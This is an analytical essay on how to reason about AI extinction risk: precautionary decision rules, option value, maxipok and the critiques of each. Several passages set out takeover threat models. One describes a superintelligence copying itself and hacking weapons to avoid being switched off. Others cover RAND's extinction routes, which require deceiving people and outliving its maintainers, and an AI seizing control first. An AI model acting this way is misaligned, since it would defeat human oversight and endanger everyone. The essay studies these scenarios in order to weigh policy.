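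Uneven ability is weak evidence of safety, because an AI could be bad at many things and still be good enough at hacking to do enormous damage. Newport accepts this and expects serious harm even without superintelligence. He reports that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. If the scan covered ten million records and would have caught every such incident, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in three million. But the scan covered ordinary coding agents, and Newport's argument is that the dangerous kind is different.

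Other critics attack the people giving the warnings. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. They may well have an interest in making their products sound powerful, which is a reason to trust their estimates less, but it does not show what the right estimate is. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) objects to a similar attack in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which dismissed the concerns of leading scientists as fearmongering without assembling comparable expertise on the other side.

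### Gaps in the critics' arguments

Most of these criticisms appeared in magazines, newspapers and blogs, where nobody has to set out premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to do this for three common arguments, and concluded that none gives a compelling reason to set the risk aside. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the team is not entirely neutral.)

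The first argument, also the main theme of Nature's editorial, is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. This is true only if extinction talk has effects such as attracting investment or turning politicians' attention to future systems, and those effects draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of either. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what one would expect if extinction talk were distracting politicians.

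Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, and the catastrophe headlines did not distract them from those harms. However, the Noema essay was mostly about the kind of choice a legislature faces when it has time for only one bill, whereas newspaper readers can worry about both problems at once. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, concedes that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems, but argues that they should still understand the threat of extinction. Even if the warnings do distract people,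 they could still be true.

Another popular argument holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so we should work on those failings and needn't put much effort into studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter. If every mistake in building or using a machine counts as a human failing, the argument's premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance about AI.

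Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the checkpoints argument, which they take partly from the Noema essay, is the most relevant to possibilistic reasoning. They divide the checkpoints into those before anyone builds a superintelligence and those after. Before one is built, people would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and then agree not to build it. But new abilities have surprised developers before, and no AI company paused for six months when the 2023 letter asked them to. Once a superintelligence exists, they argue, it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places, making it nearly impossible to switch off.

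The second half of this reply is itself a string of possibilities. It defines superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, then works out what such a thing could do, which is the habit Nordmann complained about. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reply is trying to prove. It reconstructs the checkpoints argument as a claim that people can prevent disaster, and a plausible way for every checkpoint to fail is enough to cast doubt on that claim. It does not show that disaster is likely or refute the Noema essay's weaker claim that extinction is improbable.

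Settling that would require estimating how often the checkpoints would fail and whether they would fail together. Suppose there are five, and each has a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous AI. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, which most people would call extremely unlikely. But if the same commercial pressure that makes one fail would make the rest fail too, the chance is 1 in 10.

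## The case for planning around worst cases when the odds are unknown

Safeguards against superintelligent AI have no track record to show whether they would fail separately or together. Defenders of worst-case thinking argue that people often have to decide without knowing such things, and that inventing a probability is worse than admitting they don't have one. They have suggested several ways to decide without probabilities, though some of these still require a judgement about likelihood.

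### Disasters too rare to count

Clarke's case against relying on probability is partly statistical. Car insurers can predict next year's claims because crashes are common and the yearly totals change little. In *Possibilistic thinking*, he argues that large disasters do not follow a normal curve, in which most events lie close to the average. Suppose a country has had ten chemical accidents that each killed 20 people. If an eleventh kills 20,000, the average rises from 20 deaths to more than 1,800, so the old average was almost useless for planning.

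A poor fit to the normal curve doesn't make probability useless, because statisticians have other curves for things like earthquakes, where a few events cause most of the damage. Clarke's argument is stronger where there is no record of past cases, as with human extinction.

Clarke's examples, from an interview about his book, are weaker than his statistics because he chose disasters that had already happened. He mentions Chernobyl and September 11, which both had a low probability at any given time, and asks who would now say we should have ignored them. He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that things that have never happened before happen all the time. But planners in 1985 could have listed many other disasters that seemed just as improbable. Even if they had known that a few would occur, they would not have known which to prepare for.

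Clarke also points to life insurance, which people buy although they will probably not die today. But insurers set their prices from mortality tables, so life insurance is a clear example of probabilistic reasoning. Hurricane Katrina is also a poor example of a danger with unknown odds. By his own account, engineers could have prevented the flooding and researchers had a good idea of how many residents would stay, so officials neglected a danger that experts understood fairly well.

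Clarke's practical advice holds up better. Large organisations tend to fail in a disaster, so he would move resources to the local level, where the real first responder is the person in the next cubicle. Mueller and Stewart thought the government already counted too many things as critical infrastructure, but Clarke would add undertakers, because a city that can't bury its dead quickly in a severe flu epidemic has a serious problem. A planner can discover this by thinking through an epidemic step by step, and she doesn't need to know how likely one is until she decides how much to spend.

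Clarke recommends using both counterfactuals and probability to tell a good "what if" from a bad one, and so keep this kind of imagination under control. A counterfactual describes what would have followed if some detail of the past had been different. During Katrina, Lake Pontchartrain spilled into New Orleans but the Mississippi did not, although worst-case planners had expected it to, even in a weaker storm. Asking what would have happened to the city if the river had spilled over too is a good "what if", because only one thing has to change.

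Someone could do the same with the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, and ask what would have happened if nobody had noticed them for another month. This is more disciplined than imagining a superintelligence from nothing, but it can't produce a scenario close to extinction, because that would require changing a great many facts at once.

### Shown to be possible, or just not excluded

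The philosopher Gregor Betz gives a more exact account of reasoning from possibilities. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 and Sunstein also uses. Betz thinks predictions about the global climate often fall under uncertainty, because we know only which outcomes are possible.

By "possible" he means consistent with everything we currently know. He calls a scenario verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with this knowledge, and falsified if someone has shown that it conflicts with it. Many scenarios have been described but neither verified nor falsified. People can say "we can't rule it out" about these as well as about verified scenarios, so a reader can't tell from the phrase whether anyone has shown that the scenario is possible.

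The main example in Betz's *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016) is sea-level rise. Betz recounts that the UN's climate panel took its 2001 range of possible rises entirely from computer models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. Scientists had shown that the rises within the range were possible, but not that a larger rise was impossible, so it was a mistake to read the top of the range as a limit.

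Betz finds a related gap in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that no consistent theory allowed such black holes to be stable and to draw in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that a theory nobody has thought of yet could allow them. His logic is right, but it applies to any machine, so the possibility of an unimagined theory is not by itself a reason to switch anything off.

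Betz also opposes planning only for the worst scenario. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear plants would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the economics minister concluded that this was enough. Betz objects that if people may pick one scenario and ignore the others, they can justify any decision. A minister who looked only at the €77.4 billion estimate would have made the same mistake, but on the side of caution. In a 2015 article, Betz concludes that policy should take into account verified, falsified and merely articulated possibilities.

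The climate scientist Judith Curry builds on this to grade worst cases. A "plausible" worst case contains at most one assumption on the border of the impossible. A "possible" one contains several but survives attempts to refute it, and a "conceivable" one does not survive them. Curry stresses that her scale does not measure probability. But counting far-fetched assumptions is close to roughly estimating likelihood, and she accepts that a scenario becomes less likely as it relies on more independent assumptions.

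Philosophers still disagree about whether possibilities can replace probabilities in climate science. Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, argues that they can't. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, replies that the case for possibilities still holds if people are careful about what they mean by "possible".

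### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The nearest thing to this kind of analysis for AI is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American that his team had seen forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at anything from 0 to 10%, and doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers. The team therefore set likelihood aside and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried.

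Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One good scenario would disprove it. The three then worked through nuclear war, disease and climate change, checking in each case whether anyone would survive.

They judged that people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. They found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100% lethal, though the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated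 themselves.

The climate scenario involved much more powerful greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide, because the team thought carbon dioxide could not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Factories can already make these gases, which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would be enough to leave people nowhere on Earth to live.

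To carry out any of these plans, the AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to bring about. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

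Betz's distinction helps interpret the results. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of the gases as "a true extinction threat" and its caveat that AI's part in releasing them was unclear. The team had therefore verified that the gases could kill everyone, but not that an AI could get them made in secret. About pathogens, the researchers wrote only that "we cannot rule out the possibility". They found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons, which refutes the routes they considered but, as with the collider, leaves open any they missed.

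The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected that an advanced AI would not have to limit itself to three methods. The group's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that an AI would more likely take control first, and that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

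Rotterdam is a poor guide to how an AI would get that far, because the German army was already in the country and a single government could surrender. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. But it is right that RAND tested only the direct methods of killing. The need for human maintainers would only delay extinction, for the same reason that the Noema essay's argument about dependence on workers weakens over time.

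### Choosing the least bad worst case

Even a complete list of possible outcomes does not tell anyone what to do. Someone who follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with four numbers, which could be a farmer's harvest in tonnes:

| | Normal year | Drought | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
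| Crop A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Crop B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

A farmer who follows maximin plants crop A, because 6 tonnes is better than 5. Now suppose she learns that the chance of a drought is only 1%. Crop A would give her 6.99 tonnes on average and crop B 14.9, but maximin still tells her to plant A. If *p* is the probability of a drought, the average harvests are:

A = 7 − *p*

B = 15 − 10*p*

Crop B gives the larger average harvest whenever *p* is below 8/9 (about 89%). Maximin does not use *p*, so a farmer following it makes the same choice whether *p* is 1% or 99%.

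The choice depends instead on which outcomes she lists. If she adds a beetle that eats only crop A, the worst outcome for A drops to zero and she should plant B, however rare the beetle is. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) credits the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with the point that deciding what counts as possible can matter as much as choosing the decision rule.

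*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving worst cases special weight. People may be unable to assign sharp probabilities, and so decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Or they may care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds, like someone who refuses to bet her house on a fair coin toss despite a good payoff. Only the first reason depends on not knowing the odds, so someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% can still appeal to the second, but has to defend that estimate.

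### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Since maximin gives such bad advice to the farmer, its defenders restrict it. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls for conditions under which he thinks the rule is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
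- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

AI probably meets the condition that the odds are unknown. Axios quotes the view that people who give odds of AI doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". But relying on unknown odds makes maximin awkward for anyone who warns that extinction is likely. If they trust their estimate, they can calculate an expected loss from it and don't need maximin, but if they think all such estimates are worthless, they can use maximin only if they stop calling extinction likely.

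The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and they care a great deal. A patient with an incurable disease would hardly regard a cure as a small gain over the guaranteed minimum. On another reading of the condition, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Many people would say this of extinction. Taken literally, though, this would forbid any project that raised the chance of extinction even slightly, and no society follows that rule.

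Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but Gardiner's argument also requires an acceptable minimum that someone can guarantee. If one government stops its own companies, developers elsewhere may continue, and its citizens still face nuclear war and pandemics. A worldwide halt that every country obeyed would come closer to guaranteeing that minimum, but no government can choose such a halt alone.

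Whether the threat is realistic depends on how we judge realism without probabilities. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking for scientific arguments, such as those based on precedent, analogy and coherence with what we know. He adds that a threat can be plausible in this sense even if we think it is almost impossible. AI extinction would pass this test more easily now than in 2006, since companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. But a test that admits almost impossible threats excludes very little, and excluding them would require a judgment about likelihood, which the test was meant to avoid.

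AI therefore meets some of Gardiner's conditions but fails, or arguably fails, the one about benefits. This undermines the argument that maximin requires a shutdown, but it doesn't show that going ahead is wise. Vermeer goes further than his study allows when he writes that we shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". His team set likelihood aside, so they couldn't tell whether the benefits were worth the danger.

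Some philosophers doubt that any single rule can capture our intuitions about precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a few practices from navigational systems match those intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

### Worst cases on both sides

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Friedman illustrated the same objection with asbestos. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful as a guide only because people look at some of the dangers and overlook the rest.

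The overlooked dangers of halting AI development are easy to find. A halt could delay cures, and if only one country halted, a hostile state could take the lead. One can also imagine a future plague that would cause human extinction unless an advanced AI stopped it. If that possibility counts, the worst outcome is extinction whether or not people build the AI, so comparing worst cases, as maximin does, gives no reason to prefer either choice.

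The best reply is that finding a disaster on each side only starts the comparison. Betz calls such arguments weak and preliminary, because they consider only some of the possible effects and should be replaced by more detailed reasoning. Millions of people could die if cures are delayed, but the survivors could still build AI later, whereas nobody can undo extinction. The scenario of a plague that only AI could stop is also much less well supported than that of losing control of AI, so a planner can give it less weight.

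The hostile state is a more serious problem because its rulers might use a lead in AI to dominate everyone else permanently, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. But racing them does not remove the danger of losing control of AI, and probably increases it if developers cut back on testing to save time. Which danger is greater depends on how likely the state is to win, how it would behave afterwards, and how much a race would raise the chance of an accident.

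These are questions about likelihood. The reply to Sunstein therefore works, but it requires abandoning the idea that one can choose well from possibilities alone. Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases, and according to Betz, Sunstein's conditions for it are weaker than Gardiner's.

Some decision theorists try to count missed benefits without using probabilities. Under a rule called minimax regret, a person looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the option for which this gap is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and would in any case harm animals that drink there. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

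| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Someone following maximin would leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of doing so is −12, compared with −17 for treating it. Someone following minimax regret would treat the lake, because leaving it alone could turn out 7 points worse than treating it, while treating it could turn out only 5 points worse than leaving it alone. Both rules are cautious, and the facts don't settle which one is right.

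People can sometimes avoid the dilemma by choosing precautions that are useful in any case. Vermeer recommends monitoring for pandemics, cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and funding AI safety research. These would reduce other dangers even if no AI ever attacked humanity, so a government can justify them with much less confidence in the extinction scenario than a halt would require.

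### A lower bar for bigger disasters

The philosopher Huw Price makes a more modest demand in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This principle is probabilistic, since to apply it someone has to judge whether the probability is low enough for a loss of that size.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted such a failure six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

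NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers had no large body of statistics either, and Price uses this to answer the complaint that AI researchers lack objective probabilities. Rough expert judgement is often all anyone has, and doing nothing is also a choice. Price admits that the Thiokol engineers had the advantage of judging a system they had designed, while AI researchers are judging one that doesn't exist yet.

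Price then asks how safe AI ought to be, using airline safety as a benchmark. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten our species.

The comparison lacks a clear unit, because AI has no equivalent of a flight. If the limit applied to each new model, and companies released a hundred models a year for a century, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000. If it applied to all AI for all time, nobody could show that any developer had met it.

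Price also moves between two thresholds, the risk at which people should start to take a danger seriously and the risk they should be willing to accept. The first can be very low because considering a danger takes little effort. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where doctors test many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. This policy makes sense because a false alarm means only a few tests and some hours in hospital. A false alarm that halted AI for decades would do far more harm, so the example supports funding research and listening to warnings better than it supports a ban.

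If the threshold fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 for seven astronauts would become roughly 1 in 100 trillion for eight billion people. No one can estimate a probability that small, and a rule that required acting on such numbers would be open to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines every decision. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that it doesn't matter for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". His case for taking AI seriously therefore depends on whether those claims are well founded.

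## Irreversible loss and the maxipok rule

A farmer who loses a harvest to drought can plant again the next year, but human extinction is permanent. Defenders of worst-case thinking rely heavily on this difference. In the 1970s economists worked out how much extra caution an irreversible decision deserves, and their answer depends on probabilities and on whether people can learn anything by waiting.

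### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea of quasi-option value, loosely called option value, in 1974, as did Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because the forest may hold valuable genetic information that nobody has looked for yet. If the government waits, it can still clear the forest later, but once the forest is cleared, it can't be brought back. Keeping the forest therefore has an extra value, its quasi-option value, which comes from being able to decide with better information.

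The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to build a powerful AI system. Suppose that building it now gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is not. Waiting a year costs 1 and reveals which is true, so a company that waits will build only a safe system. If *p* is the probability of disaster, the average results are:

Build now = 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

Wait = 10(1 − *p*) − 1 = 9 − 10*p*

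| Chance of disaster | Build now | Wait and find out | Never build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.95 | 0 | Build now |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 50% | −45 | 4 | 0 | Wait |
| 95% | −94.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Never build |

Waiting is better than building now if *p*, the chance of disaster, is above 1%, and better than giving up if *p* is below 90%. The 1% threshold is the cost of waiting divided by the loss that waiting could prevent, so if that loss were 10,000, the threshold would fall to 1 in 10,000. A very large irreversible loss can therefore justify waiting even when disaster is very unlikely, but the company still has to judge whether *p* is above the threshold.

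Irreversibility matters here because the company cannot undo the loss of 100. If it could switch the system off at the first sign of trouble and lose only 1, waiting would never be the better choice, because building would test the system at no greater loss.

If the year's wait teaches the company nothing, it has lost 1 and faces the same choice as before, so waiting is never the best option. It should build at once if *p* is below 1/11 (about 9.1%) and otherwise not build at all. If the wait has a 50% chance of settling the question, waiting beats building when *p* is above 2%. If the chance is only 10%, waiting is never worthwhile.

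Anyone who uses option value to argue for a pause in AI development has to explain what people would learn during the pause. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists the futility of trial and error among the distinguishing features of existential risks, since people cannot learn from a mistake that wipes them out. Researchers would have to learn from weaker systems or from theory instead. If the only way to find out whether a superintelligence is safe were to build one, a pause would delay the risk without reducing it.

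Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it couldn't recover, but the planet keeps warming. An AI company that waits may let a less careful rival build first. This would raise the harm from waiting well above 1, and the 1% threshold would rise with it.

Option value can also be small. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

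### Sunstein on irreversible and catastrophic harm

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein applies option value to regulation. He proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. But regulators who know only that the harm is possible can't tell when the option's price is too high.

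Sunstein proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, under which governments take special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probability of the catastrophe may be unknown. Someone who reasons entirely from probabilities can accept the first two grounds, but only the third is a reason to plan around the worst case without estimating how likely it is.

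In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forward. Delay can also bring irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while regulators wait for more evidence. He distinguishes a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something unique. Extinction would be both, since it would end all later choices and destroy something irreplaceable.

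### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom thinks an existential catastrophe would be so large a loss that anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should usually put preventing one first. His maxipok rule, introduced in 2002, is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He restated it in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

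In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes 10¹³ stars with about 10¹⁰ people around each, or 10²³ people at any one time, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion potential lives. The number is far higher if computers can run simulated people. Bostrom supposes that each star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, which allows 10³⁸ lives a century.

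Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed in developing technology, although his argument may seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes only 1% of a billion-year future. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point gains as much as the delay loses. A utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible, should therefore accept a delay of millions of years in return for a small increase in safety.

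In 2013 he made a similar calculation that counted only lives on Earth. If a billion people at a time can live on the planet for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives on average.

With numbers this large, almost any reduction in the risk outweighs almost any ordinary good, so the calculation is exposed to Pascal's mugging.

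### Maxipok is not maximin

Maximin and maxipok both give special attention to catastrophe, but they lead to different choices. Suppose one policy leaves a 2% chance of extinction and another leaves a 1% chance. Extinction is the worst outcome of both, so someone following maximin has no reason to prefer either, while someone following maxipok picks the second. Bostrom also noted that nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction entirely. Someone following maximin would therefore have to act as if extinction were coming, which would probably mean enjoying the time left.

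Maxipok is probabilistic rather than possibilistic. Following it requires judging which action makes catastrophe less likely, but not knowing exactly how likely catastrophe is. Still, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. He called this his subjective opinion, and it covered all causes with no time limit. He added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

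Maxipok doesn't consider how large a precaution's drawbacks are or how good the "okay" outcomes are. Bostrom's enormous population figures are supposed to make these omissions harmless, and most objections to the rule are about whether they do.

### Futures that are neither okay nor ruined

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that following maxipok could make the future worse. Suppose terrorist groups could soon kill everyone with engineered diseases. Countries could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government, but that government would be more authoritarian and would permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%.

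MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (*P* − *P*₀) × *V*₀ + *P* × (*V* − *V*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and *V* is the average value of the future if they take it and avoid catastrophe. *P*₀ and *V*₀ are the same quantities if they do nothing. If *V*₀ is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by preventing extinction and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse, so its overall effect is −4. A follower of maxipok counts only the gain and supports the government.

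The rule would still be safe if every future anyone could bring about were either excellent or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this.

One argument for the maxipok rule is that any reasonably good society might keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Critics reply that an immortal dictator might find out what is right and not care. Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it. The critics doubt there is a similar limit to how bad it can be, so terrible futures could still differ enormously. Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, making everything else nearly worthless by comparison. The critics are undecided about this, but point out that groups with different values might divide up space. If half the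 groups used their share in the best way, the future would have about half of its possible value.

Several readers defended maxipok in an online discussion of MacAskill and Assadi's summary, *Against Maxipok*. One argued that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful, and that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that people would do better with a different one. The same reader suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such changes would themselves count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already tells people to prevent. Another reader thought the rule had a practical advantage, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

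Bostrom's writing gives the first reader some support. In 2002 he called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb and said there were clearly moral objectives other than preventing a terminal disaster. But in 2003 he put it more strongly, writing that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

The world government example shows that the rule can fail, but not how often. The 5% loss is invented, and if it were only 0.5%, the government would be worth having. Determining whether a real case is an exception requires estimating both how much the precaution would reduce the risk and how much damage it would do.

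### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's treat a reduction in risk over one period as if it reduced the risk over humanity's whole future. He also says they ignore the background risk from other dangers and assume that future populations will be about as large as their surroundings can support, although people may choose to have fewer children.

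The first two corrections matter because preventing one catastrophe gives humanity a long future only if it also survives all the later ones. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk raises that average to five. If the risk is 1% in every century, eliminating this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain in both cases is one century, far less than the billion years in Bostrom's calculation. To have even a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk down to about 1 in 2 million in every century.

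The higher the risk of extinction in later centuries, the less value there is in surviving this one. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that extinction is likely now and that the danger will continue. The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, because people who survive the arrival of superintelligence and settle other planets may face very little risk afterwards.

If that is true, the expected number of lives at stake is again enormous. Even with only a 1% chance that it is true and that humanity would go on to have all 10¹⁶ lives, 10¹⁴ lives would be at stake on average. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then save a trillion lives on average. Thorstad's corrections therefore leave open the possibility that reducing the risk is important, but they show that Bostrom's argument also depends on the probability that humanity will become extremely safe, which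 no one has any experience to help them estimate.

### A definition with ethics in it

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the most influential writers in the field define existential catastrophe as the loss of a particular future, one with advanced technology and enormous numbers of happy people. Under this definition, they argue, humanity living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without much technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Bostrom did write in 2002 that failing to develop a technological civilisation would be an existential disaster.

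Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They mention a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They grant that an unusual view may still be right, but they want researchers to separate the study of how people might go extinct from the question of what would be good or bad about it.

Their objection exposes a problem with published probabilities. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because only one of them counts a stagnant but contented world as such a catastrophe. The objection is much weaker against warnings of extinction, since people don't have to be utilitarians to think the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible.

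Cremer and Kemp also worry that efforts to prevent a catastrophe could themselves do great harm. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an example of what they fear. He imagines that some countries refuse to regulate a technology that could produce self-replicating machines capable of destroying all life, and argues that other states may have to use force against them preemptively. He specifies that doing nothing would very probably destroy humanity. A leader who accepted his conclusion without this premise would be reasoning much as the Bush administration did about Iraq.

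### Counting only people alive now

People can ignore all these future lives and still care about extinction. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers the view that we have obligations mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short by about 40 years on average, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom thought this loss was roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction very important but not more important than everything else.

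With today's population of about eight billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, enough to justify enormous spending. Cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point would save 80 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's 2013 calculation, which includes future people. People who count only the living therefore have good reason to act on a substantial probability of extinction from AI, but not to sacrifice everything else to reduce that probability by a tiny amount.

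People who count only the welfare of those already alive have more reason to hurry. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps with hugely extended lives. They would have to be alive when the technology arrived, so this view has to weigh deaths from old age against the danger of rushing.

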